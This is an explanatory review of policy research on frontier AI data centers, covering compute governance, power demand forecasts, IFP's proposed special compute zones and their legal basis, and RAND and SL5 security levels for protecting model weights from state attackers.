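# Securing and governing frontier AI data centers: policy research on siting, energy and physical security

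## Why do researchers want to govern AI through its data centers?

Frontier AI data centers are where companies train and run the most capable AI models. Since 2024, researchers at two American organizations have produced much of the policy work on where to build these sites, how to power them and how to keep foreign spies out. Both groups start from the view that data centers are the part of AI development that a government can most easily control. At the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, Brian Potter wrote the first part of the series *Compute in America* (2024), on the engineering of AI data centers. Tim Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the second and third parts, on the obstacles to building them in the United States and the policies that might help. At RAND, a nonprofit research organization, Sella Nevo and colleagues published *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), on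 how to protect a trained model from theft.

The buildings hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs) from Nvidia or similar designs like Google's TPUs. Fast network links join the chips into a cluster, which works on one task and may span several data centers. Much of the remaining equipment supplies power or removes heat. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the largest site in November 2026 was in New Carlisle, Indiana, owned by Amazon and used by the AI developer Anthropic. Its computing equipment could draw about 1,037 megawatts, or just over one gigawatt (GW). That is about the output of one large nuclear reactor and more than the roughly 800 megawatts that the city of San Diego draws on average. Such sites cost tens of billions of dollars. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capital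 cost of a site in Memphis at $35.8 billion. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

The chips are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing huge amounts of text and other data and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model's output is good. Inference runs the finished model for users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had 1.9 GW of computing capacity at the end of 2025, and that it used about half of its capacity over that year for inference and the rest for research and training.

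A trained model's weights are a file, and anyone who copies that file can run the model with far less hardware than training required. Fist and Datta of the Institute for Progress cite reports that training GPT-4 took 25,000 GPUs running for 95 days. Running a single copy of a model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Serving the general public takes thousands, but an intelligence agency that wants the model for its own staff doesn't need to do that.

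### The chokepoint argument

The paper by Sastry and colleagues, nineteen authors from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes, also gave the argument for governing AI through its hardware its standard form. AI development needs data, algorithms and computing power, or compute. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and nearly impossible to recall. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is physical, and it is scarce at the frontier, where the amount developers used to train notable models had doubled about every six months since 2010.

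They argue that four properties make compute governable. It is detectable, because large-scale AI work needs thousands of chips in a big building with a large power supply. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot have the same computing time. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and measure their speed. Its supply chain is concentrated, with a handful of firms dominating chip design, fabrication and the machines that fabrication requires. Governments can use these properties to see who is developing what, steer computing power toward some uses and away from others, and enforce rules.

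Most of that concerns chips, which are harder to withhold than the theory suggests. In research collected in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Isabel Juniewicz estimated that smugglers brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China through 2025, despite US export controls. Her median estimate is about a third of all the computing power in China. A gigawatt data center is too large to smuggle, which is one reason to shift controls from chips to data centers.

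Researchers argue for governing AI at its data centers partly because frontier models need very large clusters, which few companies can pay for. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent it from cloud companies, so conditions placed on those companies also affect the AI developers. The sites are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents a public database that researchers compiled from satellite images, permits and other open sources. Every site also needs electricity and official approvals, and governments can influence how quickly it gets them.

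Delays are expensive for data center developers. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, modeled the finances of a 100-megawatt data center in ten countries. In their model of the American site, a one-year delay reduced its lifetime value by about $550 million, or roughly 5.5 percent. Doubling the price of electricity reduced it by less. They call their conclusions tentative and trust the trends more than any single figure. Even so, a government that can save a developer a year can ask for inspections or better security in return.

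The same numbers show that this leverage is limited, because developers that want speed will build elsewhere if conditions slow construction too much. To power Colossus 2 in Tennessee, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly for faster approval, according to Epoch AI. In the Carnegie model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates lead the ranking of countries, but one year of extra delay drops the United States to fifth.

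Governments also can't see everything that happens in a data center. A satellite image doesn't show which models are inside. Sastry and colleagues point out that finding this out requires the owner to monitor and report how customers use the machines, which raises privacy problems. Outside measurements are also rough. Epoch AI's November ranking lists Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, while another of its pages lists it at 1,246, perhaps because the site grew between counts.

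The giant sites do not hold most of the world's AI chips. When Epoch AI launched its database, the 13 American sites in it had about 15 percent of the total, and Epoch AI has since estimated that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers. Rules for the largest sites would therefore cover the training of the most capable models but miss much ordinary use. They would also cover less of the training if developers learned to spread it over many smaller sites. In 2024, Fist and Datta expected future clusters to span several campuses.

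### The case for building at home

A government can set conditions only on sites within its reach, so location matters to Fist and Datta of the Institute for Progress, who gave three reasons to keep the most advanced sites in the United States. First, the companies that can build and use the biggest data centers will capture much of the economic value of AI. Second, if developers train the most powerful models abroad, the US government is less likely to have meaningful oversight of the training or of whether dangerous capabilities reach bad actors. Third, theft is less likely to succeed at a US site, because US intelligence agencies have more resources and expertise than their counterparts elsewhere and have the authority to respond to cyberattacks on assets in the country.

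Most of the world's advanced AI computing capacity is already in the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that the country had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters as of May 2025, and China 14 percent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), a study of 500 systems, found nearly the same split. In October 2026, researchers at Epoch AI took a different approach, using customs records and Chinese production data, and estimated that 72 percent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Fist and Datta worried that a shortage of electricity in the United States might push the next round of construction abroad.

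Their three reasons are not equally strong. The economic one would apply to any valuable industry and has little to do with governing AI. Location makes oversight easier but does not guarantee it. The Carnegie authors argue that a government can more easily inspect and bargain with a company that has sunk capital into its territory, but they add that a host country does not automatically control the models that companies train there. The United States is in a better position than most hosts because the leading developers are also American.

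Fist and Datta argue that protection by the intelligence agencies would improve the odds of preventing theft, though they note that the NSA and the CIA have both lost sensitive material to thieves. They also doubt that companies will do enough unprompted, because the theft of a powerful model could harm all of society, while a company that pays for strong security falls behind its rivals. They therefore propose "special compute zones" that tie faster permits and power to security requirements, with the five security levels from Nevo and colleagues as a yardstick.

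### Know-how that leaves with the staff

Site security suits model weights because a company can keep the file on a limited number of servers and guard those. A rival can also steal the knowledge of how to build such a model, which is much harder to confine. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a RAND report that Nevo co-wrote, covers the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems: a new model architecture, a way of cleaning training data, a trick that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Such insights are valuable. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute that a language model needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months because of better algorithms. A thief can also use a stolen technique to improve every model they build afterwards, while stolen weights give them only one model.

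The RAND team consulted 20 experts, who rated how feasible each method of attack would be for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the top operations of the most capable states. The resulting catalog lists 44 attack vectors in nine categories, including bribery, planted job candidates, poisoned software and looking over someone's shoulder. Some insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Participants thought that even the idea behind the transformer, the architecture that made today's language models possible, was compact enough to escape through an overheard phone call or small talk at a party. They considered human sources the most serious threat. These are a small group's judgments, not a count of actual thefts, but they fit what one would expect of knowledge that people carry in their heads.

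The authors define five levels of protection for insights, one for each class of attacker, which build on the levels for weights. The lowest two amount to good ordinary practice. The third adds formal compartments, in which staff see only what their work requires, and programs to catch insider threats. The fourth adds rooms shielded against electronic eavesdropping and restrictions on employees' travel. The fifth calls for isolated facilities, vetted staff and possibly living quarters on site. Experts from conventional cybersecurity questioned whether some of the physical measures were worth the money, but those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential. Much of this concerns offices, laptops and people, so securing the data center alone would leave much of the problem unsolved.

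Guarding the weights would still help in two ways. Weights reveal some of the techniques used to train them, so protecting the file protects those techniques too. More importantly, stolen techniques are of little use without the compute, data and engineers to apply them. As long as large clusters are scarce outside the United States and its partners, a thief would also have to find enough compute.

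It is debatable how much efficiency gains weaken the case for governing AI through data centers. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power, according to public reports cited by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, although analysts put its total hardware spending at well over $500 million. Algorithmic progress also reduces the compute needed for a given capability over time. If that requirement falls by a factor of three each year, it will be about a ninth of its original level after two years. Fist and Datta reply that better algorithms also make large clusters more productive. That keeps the owners of large clusters ahead, but it does not stop a rival from reaching today's level later.

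### Copying a model from its answers

The other way around a guarded site is distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. This requires no break-in or informant. Companies routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

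That September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, made a broader accusation. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026) names the same three firms along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies say the firms got around regional restrictions with the help of a gray market of intermediaries known as "transfer stations".

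Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, and the agencies' chronology is imprecise in places. They list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek had used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after both DeepSeek models were out. Anthropic can count the traffic on its own service, but it is harder to establish how much that traffic contributed to any Chinese model's ability.

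Fences and guards cannot stop this kind of copying, because it uses the answers that the operator sells to customers. The useful controls are in how the operator runs the service. NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to look for signs like new accounts that immediately hit maximum usage, to alter the model's answers subtly when they suspect copying, and to share information with cloud platforms and other providers. A government that sets conditions on data centers could require some of this monitoring, but it would not catch everything. Martindale (2026) notes in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that direct campaigns may be simple enough to stop, but a copier can also buy conversations from third parties.

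Someone who copies a model by distillation gets an imitation of its behavior but not its weights, and still needs a cluster to train the imitation. Distillation also works only on models that outsiders can query. When a company keeps its strongest model for internal use, a rival who wants that model has to steal the weights, so the security of the site matters a great deal.

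## How would special compute zones trade power and permits for security?

Tight security at an AI data center is expensive. Under IFP's proposal, the US government would give developers faster access to electricity and permits in exchange for it. Developers will want that deal only if power is hard to get, so the plan depends on a forecast of how much power AI will need.

### How much power will AI need?

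In October 2024 the Institute for Progress predicted that the largest training clusters would need about 5 GW by 2030. It also expected AI data centers worldwide, which then had about 10 GW, to need over 130 GW more, while American generating capacity would grow by only 30 GW.

The cluster forecast starts from the compute used to train the leading models, which had grown about fivefold each year. A developer can put off building a bigger cluster by training for longer or by using its chips more fully. GPT-4 took 95 days to train, and a run could last about 14 months, or 4.4 times as long, before the developer would do better to start later with improved chips and software. Even if no chip ever waited for data, fuller use would increase compute by at most another factor of 2.5. Together, the two measures could get up to 11 times as much compute from the same cluster. With demand growing fivefold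 a year, that would delay the need for a bigger one by about 18 months at most.

The 130 GW figure is less reliable. Fist and Datta started with the 4.8 million AI chips shipped in 2023, assumed that shipments would grow 50 percent a year and that owners would retire a quarter of their chips annually, and multiplied by the power each chip needs. Their result is higher than all four of the other estimates they list, the lowest of which is about 20 GW, from Goldman Sachs. At the growth rate they assume, shipments would reach about 82 million chips in 2030, not the 40 million they give. They also compare worldwide demand with American supply, although some of the new data centers would be built abroad in any case.

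Later forecasts were higher still. In *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth* (2025), Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim of RAND extrapolated from chip supply and projected worldwide demand of 68 GW by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. They also projected single training sites of up to 1 GW by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030. TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reprinted their key findings. Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025) estimates that the United States alone will need 50 GW or more by 2028, with single training runs using 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028. Anthropic buys a lot of computing power and would benefit from the faster permits it asks for.

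The forecasts for single sites have held up well so far. The largest site in November 2026, at New Carlisle, had just over 1 GW, and RAND's researchers had expected a site of that size by 2028. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the leading systems' power needs were doubling every year. At that rate, the largest site would have about 4 GW in late 2028, a little short of Anthropic's figure, and would pass IFP's 5 GW in 2029. Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw between 4 and 16 GW.

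Total capacity is harder to check. Galileo Research (2026), citing Epoch AI, gives about 30 GW of AI capacity in May 2026. Steady growth from 10 GW to IFP's 140 GW would have produced only about 20 GW by then, and 30 GW is roughly on course for RAND's 2027 figure. If 70 percent of the 30 GW is in the United States, American capacity would have to grow by about 40 percent a year to reach Anthropic's 50 GW by the end of 2028. But the 30 GW figure is second-hand and hard to reconcile with others. According to S&P Global, Epoch AI and EPRI, the power industry's research institute, estimated AI demand at only 5 GW in August 2025 and did not expect it to reach 50 GW until 2030. All American data centers, AI or not, used just over 200 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to *AI for AI* (2026), which works out to an average of about 23 GW.

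IFP's supply figure now looks too low, mostly because companies are building their own power plants. RAND more recently estimated that planned projects will add about 82 GW of dependable capacity by 2030, as reported in TechRepublic's *Will AI Data Centers Overwhelm the Power Grid?* Of this, 33 GW would come through the grid, close to what IFP expected, and 49 GW from "behind-the-meter" plants, which supply a site directly. Other customers need some of that power too.

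Planners can also overestimate demand. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026) describes how utilities in Washington State planned five nuclear plants for demand that never came. They finished one, and some customers in the region still pay for the others.

### Why speed matters more than the price of power

In the plan it published in early 2025, IFP compared the capital and electricity costs of a single chip. Building a data center with Nvidia's H100 cost about $45,000 per chip, or $11,250 a year over the chip's typical four-year life. An H100 draws 700 watts at full power. IFP assumed that it runs at 80 percent of that and that cooling and other overheads add a quarter, which brings the average back to 700 watts, or 6,132 kilowatt-hours a year. At 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity costs $552 a year,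 about 5 percent of the annual capital cost.

The example leaves out the rest of the server. IFP's own 2024 forecast allows up to 1,275 watts per chip for the whole server, which would raise the annual electricity bill to about $1,000, or 9 percent. The conclusion still holds, because a chip that sits idle for a month costs its owner about $940. A developer could therefore pay double for electricity all year and lose little more than it would from a one-month delay. A company that hasn't yet bought its chips, or can use them elsewhere, loses less from a delay.

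Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, tested the same idea across the continental United States. They modeled four ways of powering a site: a grid connection, on-site gas, and two designs combining solar panels with batteries. They counted both the cost of energy and the value of the computing that the owner forgoes while waiting for power. Solar with batteries was rarely the cheapest option on energy costs alone. With the lost computing included, a solar design that avoids converting direct current to alternating current was the cheapest in 85 percent of locations, or 55 percent if gas plants could be built faster than they are now.

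That is in tension with IFP's 2024 forecast, which called solar and wind mostly unsuitable because data centers need power around the clock. IFP's 2025 plan, however, accepts "sufficient battery storage" as an alternative to firm power.

### Which power plants could be ready in time?

| Source | Time to build | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | As little as 3 years, but waits of 4 to 7 years for new turbines | Turbine shortage, emissions |
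| Retiring coal plants | Already built | Pollution, limited capacity |
| Large nuclear reactors | Over 14 years for the latest US plant, under 7 for most recent Chinese ones | Cost, lack of recent US experience |
| Small modular reactors | 9 and 11 years for the first in China and Russia | Financing, fuel supply, no US plant yet |
| Advanced geothermal | 5 GW in about 5 years, in IFP's hypothetical case | Not yet proven at scale |
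| Solar with batteries | About 2 years | Higher energy cost in most places |

IFP expected gas to supply most of the new power in the short term, but GE Vernova, the largest turbine maker, had reportedly already sold out beyond 2030. By November 2026, Newkirk and colleagues reported waits of four to seven years for new turbines, depending on the model, so a company ordering one then might not receive it until the early 2030s. A gas plant also takes a decade or two to pay for itself, while the chips it powers last about four years, so its owner could be left with a plant that nobody needs.

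Coal sites already have power plants and transmission lines. IFP counted 74 coal plants, totaling 35 GW, that were due to retire by the end of 2029. In *Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, Arciniegas Rueda, Bain and colleagues (2025) considered reusing existing plants the most practical near-term option. They estimated that Rockport, a coal plant in Indiana, could provide 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030, nearly enough for one of IFP's clusters.

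New nuclear plants are a poor fit for this decade. The Vogtle plant in Georgia finished seven years late and $17 billion over budget. A planned small-reactor project in Utah collapsed after its developer, NuScale, raised the price from $59 to $89 per megawatt-hour.

IFP is more hopeful about geothermal plants that use drilling methods from the shale industry. A set of three wells can generate about 10 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts would take 1,500 wells. Oil and gas companies drilled more than that in each major shale region over five years. But the demonstration plant that IFP cites produced 3.5 megawatts. Newkirk and colleagues cite earlier work that found that small reactors and advanced geothermal were both unlikely to be ready for near-term AI demand.

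### What would each side give?

A special compute zone is a region where the federal government would speed up the construction of AI clusters of at least 5 GW. It might be on federal land, next to a nuclear plant, at a retiring coal site or above rock suited to geothermal power. Tim Fist explains in rebuilding.tech's *Establishing Special Compute Zones*, a shorter version of the plan, that a zone reduces the number of parties who have to agree and lets projects share the cost of power lines. The 5 GW threshold is about five times New Carlisle's capacity, so no single site operating in late 2026 would qualify, though a cluster that spans several sites might.

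IFP attaches security conditions because it sees a market failure in which the developer alone pays to prevent theft, but the public bears much of the harm. Each company might therefore choose weak security even if all of them would prefer an industry with strong security. IFP wants to use access to power as an incentive, so that companies with strong security can build fastest.

IFP proposed five actions for the president:

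1. Appoint an "AI data center czar" to coordinate the agencies.
2. Review federal land, old power plants and other assets that could host a zone.
3. Use the Defense Production Act (DPA), a law for mobilizing industry, to speed up permits and relieve shortages of equipment.
4. Exempt low-impact steps from full environmental review, so that federal loans can pay for early work.
5. Start programs to improve security at AI data centers.

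In return, companies would have to protect their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. IFP lists existing federal standards as a starting point, including the top level of the Pentagon's certification for contractors, but says they are not enough for AI data centers. The government would help by screening staff, tracking equipment shipments and testing defenses by trying to break in. Such conditions have precedents. Companies that took smart-grid grants in 2009 had to adopt cybersecurity plans, and the Commerce Department can take back semiconductor subsidies from companies that break the terms.

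A direct legal requirement would address the market failure more fully, because it would also bind companies that don't want federal help. IFP instead chose a bargain that the president could offer under existing law, but that companies can turn down.

### Does the law allow it?

Part of the plan has a clear legal basis. Title I of the Defense Production Act lets the president require suppliers to fill national defense orders before others, and the act's definition of national defense includes energy production. The Institute for Progress proposes using this power for turbines, transformers, switchgear and their parts. Priority orders don't create more turbines, so moving a data center up the queue makes another customer wait longer. Title III allows loans and purchase commitments to expand production.

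IFP goes further in its reading of Title III, which lets the president use its lending powers "without regard to the limitations of existing law". IFP thinks those limitations probably include procedural rules like those of the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before approving them. It thinks the clause might even override state environmental rules and local zoning. But IFP acknowledges that skipping NEPA reviews would break with past practice for DPA projects. A company that relied on this reading would be taking a legal risk, which the plan is supposed to reduce.

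IFP also relies on *Weinberger v. Catholic Action of Hawaii*, a 1981 Supreme Court case, for the idea that courts may limit remedies for NEPA violations when national security is at stake. The Court held only that the Navy did not have to publish an environmental study that would reveal whether it stored nuclear weapons at a site. Its reason was that this information was classified, which most facts about a commercial data center are not.

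NEPA exclusions are better established. An agency can define categories of action that normally have little environmental impact and approve them in weeks rather than months or years. More than 99.5 percent of federal highway projects received approval this way in fiscal 2022. Since 2023, agencies have also been able to adopt one another's exclusions. IFP wanted the Department of Energy to exclude design work and early purchases of materials, so that a reactor developer could draw on a federal loan before the full review ended. Other laws, such as the Clean Water Act, would still apply.

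Two of the NEPA rules that IFP cited no longer exist. One allowed special arrangements in emergencies, and the other let agencies withhold reviews of classified projects. Both were part of government-wide regulations that the White House Council on Environmental Quality rescinded in April 2025, leaving agencies to follow the statute and their own procedures. The next month, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies in NEPA cases. That lowered the risk of lawsuits for projects generally, including data centers outside any zone.

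NEPA also applies mainly to projects that involve federal land, money or approval, so building in a zone on federal land would subject a private data center to a law it may largely avoid on private land. However, federal land lets a developer avoid local zoning, which Anthropic describes as one of the most common reasons energy projects fail.

Congress has meanwhile worked on faster permits for everyone. The House passed the SPEED Act by 221 votes to 196 in December 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes bill to cut red tape blocking energy and infrastructure projects* (2025), but Latitude Media said it had no chance of passing the Senate as written. The lead Democratic negotiators in the Senate then paused talks because the administration was using the permit system to block offshore wind farms, according to IFP's *How to Create Real Permitting Certainty* (2026). By October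 2026 there was a deal, the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which IFP called "the most comprehensive permitting bill yet". The more such a law speeds up ordinary projects, the less a zone can offer in exchange for security, so IFP's support for general permitting reform weakens its own proposed bargain.

### Would developers still take the deal?

A developer should accept the bargain if the time it saves is worth more than the cost of the required security. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt site about $550 million, which suggests that a zone could require expensive security if it saved developers a full year. It could require very little if they could get power just as quickly elsewhere.

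In early June 2026, IFP (2026) urged the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates the interstate grid, to try a version of this exchange. FERC would offer faster grid connections to data centers that could cut their power use on demand, on condition that they met binding security standards. The conditions would have included separate networks for computing and power controls, strict limits on remote access, and outside inspections. IFP warned that an attacker who took over a large data center could destabilize the grid by switching gigawatts of demand on and off in a fraction of a second. NERC, the industry's reliability body, was unlikely to have enforceable rules for data centers before 2028.

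This request was smaller than the one in the 2025 plan. It would protect the equipment that connects a data center to the grid, but a thief could still copy a model's weights from servers elsewhere in the building.

FERC offered data centers faster access to power in exchange for lower costs to the public rather than better security. On June 18 it approved orders meant to get data centers' requests for power handled within 90 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Acts to Speed Up Power Grid Hook-Ups for AI Data Centers* (2026). In return, data centers must pay for their own power and be flexible about how much they use, as Claims Journal's *US Regulator Makes ‘Interventionist’ Pivot to Speed Data Centers* (2026) reported. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* describes the orders' five criteria as measures for speed and consumer protection.

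However, a quick answer from the grid operator doesn't guarantee power. The utility Dominion had requests for about 70 GW in its queue in February 2026, nearly three times the highest demand it had ever served, though many such requests are speculative. RAND's *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI* (2026) estimates that better connection procedures could free 65 to 130 GW by 2030, compared with 16 to 54 GW from faster permits, and says that faster permits will help little while the connection queues remain. If so, the government's most valuable offer is a grid connection, and FERC has begun to speed up connections without asking for security in return.

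Developers can also build their own power plants, as many are doing. IFP points out that this is expensive, because a site without a grid connection needs its own backup generators. But electricity is a small part of a data center's total cost, and a company in a hurry may pay extra to avoid the wait for a grid connection and the zone's security requirements.

The government can still offer a few things that companies can't easily get elsewhere: priority for scarce turbines, loans for unproven power plants, and help from the intelligence agencies. Turbine priority is probably the most tempting while the wait for turbines is several years. It would work only for a limited number of sites, since priority means little once most buyers have it. It also wouldn't give the owners of finished data centers a reason to improve their security, because those sites already have power.

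## What would it take to protect a frontier data center from a hostile state?

A government that offers faster access to power and permits in return for security must decide how much security to require. The usual benchmark comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024), which sets out what it would take to stop five classes of attacker.

### How did RAND set the levels?

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials, security staff from AI companies and specialists in insider threats. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, called attack vectors, and found real cases of most of them. The experts then rated, from 1 to 5, how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each vector in a single operation against a company with only basic defenses. The researchers generally assigned a defense to the lowest security level whose attackers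 scored above 1 on the vector it counters.

The attack vectors fall into nine categories: running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, undermining access controls, bypassing them, attacks specific to AI, covert access to data or networks, physical entry, supply chain attacks and human intelligence. An attacker may need only one of these to reach the weights, so good network security does not make up for poor staff screening. Eight of the vectors are probably out of reach for criminals and amateurs but feasible for states, and a company used to defending against criminals may not have planned for them.

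| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Main measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor authentication, software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, tracking of copies, guarded buildings, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million | Copy-resistant software for all access to weights, insider threat program, two independent layers of security |
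| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists, one year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top secret material, eight layers |

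The budgets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also used in their work on algorithmic insights, exclude the tools and access a state already has from earlier operations. The leading states can each run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year.

For data centers, the biggest change comes between SL3 and SL4. Up to SL3, a company can rely mostly on software and careful procedures. At SL4, RAND no longer counts on software or general-purpose hardware at critical points, so specialized hardware has to enforce the most important rules, and companies may have to lay out their data centers differently. One example of hardware enforcement is confidential computing, which keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, so someone who controls the rest of the server can't read them.

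RAND's security levels reflect expert opinion, and the experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but much less on the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible.

The Institute for Progress set SL4 as the goal for the next clusters. SL4 would stop most routine state operations, but it is not meant to stop the few that a state gives top priority. A cluster that trains the world's leading model is an obvious target for one of those.

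In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo called for a national program to make SL5 possible within two to three years. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Under the plan, the Defense or Energy Department would first build small pilot sites for inference, then full-scale SL5 facilities costing tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities and run them with private partners, as it does the national laboratories. The NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems every quarter to find their weaknesses.

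Nevo wanted the tools for SL5 to be ready but did not ask companies to adopt it immediately. Some of the tools take years to develop, and the government might need them at short notice. The price is also less extraordinary given that companies already spend tens of billions of dollars on a single site.

### What do existing standards miss?

Companies already follow many security standards, but IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a think tank study that drew on 21 experts, found none specific to AI data centers. It identified three neglected dangers: attackers could infer secrets from a chip's electromagnetic or power emissions, tamper with equipment before it reaches the site, or move model weights out of the building through management networks or covert channels. Several suppliers share responsibility for some of the defenses against these attacks, so each may leave the problem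 to the others. Secret chip designs also make it hard for independent researchers to look for weaknesses.

Companies are building data centers quickly, and some protections are expensive or impossible to add later. IAPS also wanted AI companies to share information about breaches with governments. After a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI decided not to tell the authorities because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

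The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) gives technical reasons why ordinary security standards fit AI training badly. Conventional security concentrates on traffic that enters or leaves a data center. In a training cluster, the chips exchange enormous amounts of data, often too much for the usual monitoring tools. Training also produces checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model that let developers resume after a failure. Existing standards don't adequately cover checkpoints, even though a thief who takes one has a portable copy of the model.

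Responding to an attack is expensive too. At $940 a month for each idle H100, stopping 100,000 of them for a day to investigate an alarm would cost about $3 million, so an operator might hesitate to do it on a weak suspicion.

The Foundation for American Innovation looked only at training sites with one owner and one user. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their hardware, so their cloud providers' staff and systems also need protection. The foundation recommended adapting existing standards rather than writing new ones. NIST, the federal standards institute, has drafted guidance on AI data center security.

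### What would an SL5 site look like?

The most detailed attempt to describe a data center protected from a hostile state comes from the SL5 Task Force, which brings together security staff from AI companies, data center operators and former government officials. It wants AI companies to have the option of Security Level 5 (SL5) by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to switch to it within six months. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice falls short of SL5, and without a change of course, AI will probably be automating AI research before any company reaches that level.

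*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft, version 0.1, published that March. It is an overlay, a set of security controls adapted from a general standard to one kind of system. The general standard is NIST's SP 800-53, which many high-security organizations already use. The overlay has 43 controls in 10 families and covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A company would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

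Under the draft, a company would train and use its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The equipment would be in rooms built to rules adapted from those for US intelligence facilities. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielded to keep radio signals from escaping, and the rooms normally have no windows. Staff enter through interlocking doors and can't bring in wireless devices. At least two authorized people must be present at all times.

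Within this isolated network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and the machines that use them. Only approved, digitally signed code can run there, and staff can't write and test code interactively. Researchers would run most of their experiments elsewhere on the network. This is a large change for companies that depend on trying ideas quickly.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge unsolved problems. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for some protections that SL5 would place in the AI chip itself, and commercial security designs generally don't cover physical attacks on the chip. Chip makers need years of notice to change this. Private companies also can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government can.

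Another weakness is that the draft lets a company's own security chief certify that its site meets the building rules, though the draft itself questions whether such certification means much. This matters especially in a bargain over power and permits, because a government that gave a developer faster access to power in return for SL5 would want its own inspectors to check.

### How would a limit on outgoing data work?

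One measure in the draft, a physical limit on how fast data can leave a weight enclave, could help even after an attacker has broken in. It works because a frontier model's weights are a very large file, while most of the results people need from the model are small.

Thiergart and colleagues don't set a speed for outgoing data, but that speed determines how long it would take to steal a model's weights. If the weights take up 2 terabytes, a thief could copy them in about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second, but would need about 23 days at 1 megabyte per second. The slower connection could still send out more than 100,000 words of text every second.

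A thief might use only a tenth of the connection to avoid attention, which would stretch the theft to nearly eight months. The developer would have much longer to notice, and the model might be out of date by the time the thief had all of it. The limit on outgoing data is less useful if a company needs to send out large amounts of images or video, or if the thief can shrink the file. Some experts RAND consulted thought such limits extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too disruptive to legitimate work.

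The limit conflicts with training one model across several sites. In a common form of training, each group of chips processes different data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their changes, and a full set of changes can be about as large as the weights. A connection fast enough to exchange them regularly is therefore fast enough for an attacker to steal the model. At 1 megabyte per second, a single 2-terabyte exchange would take 23 days.

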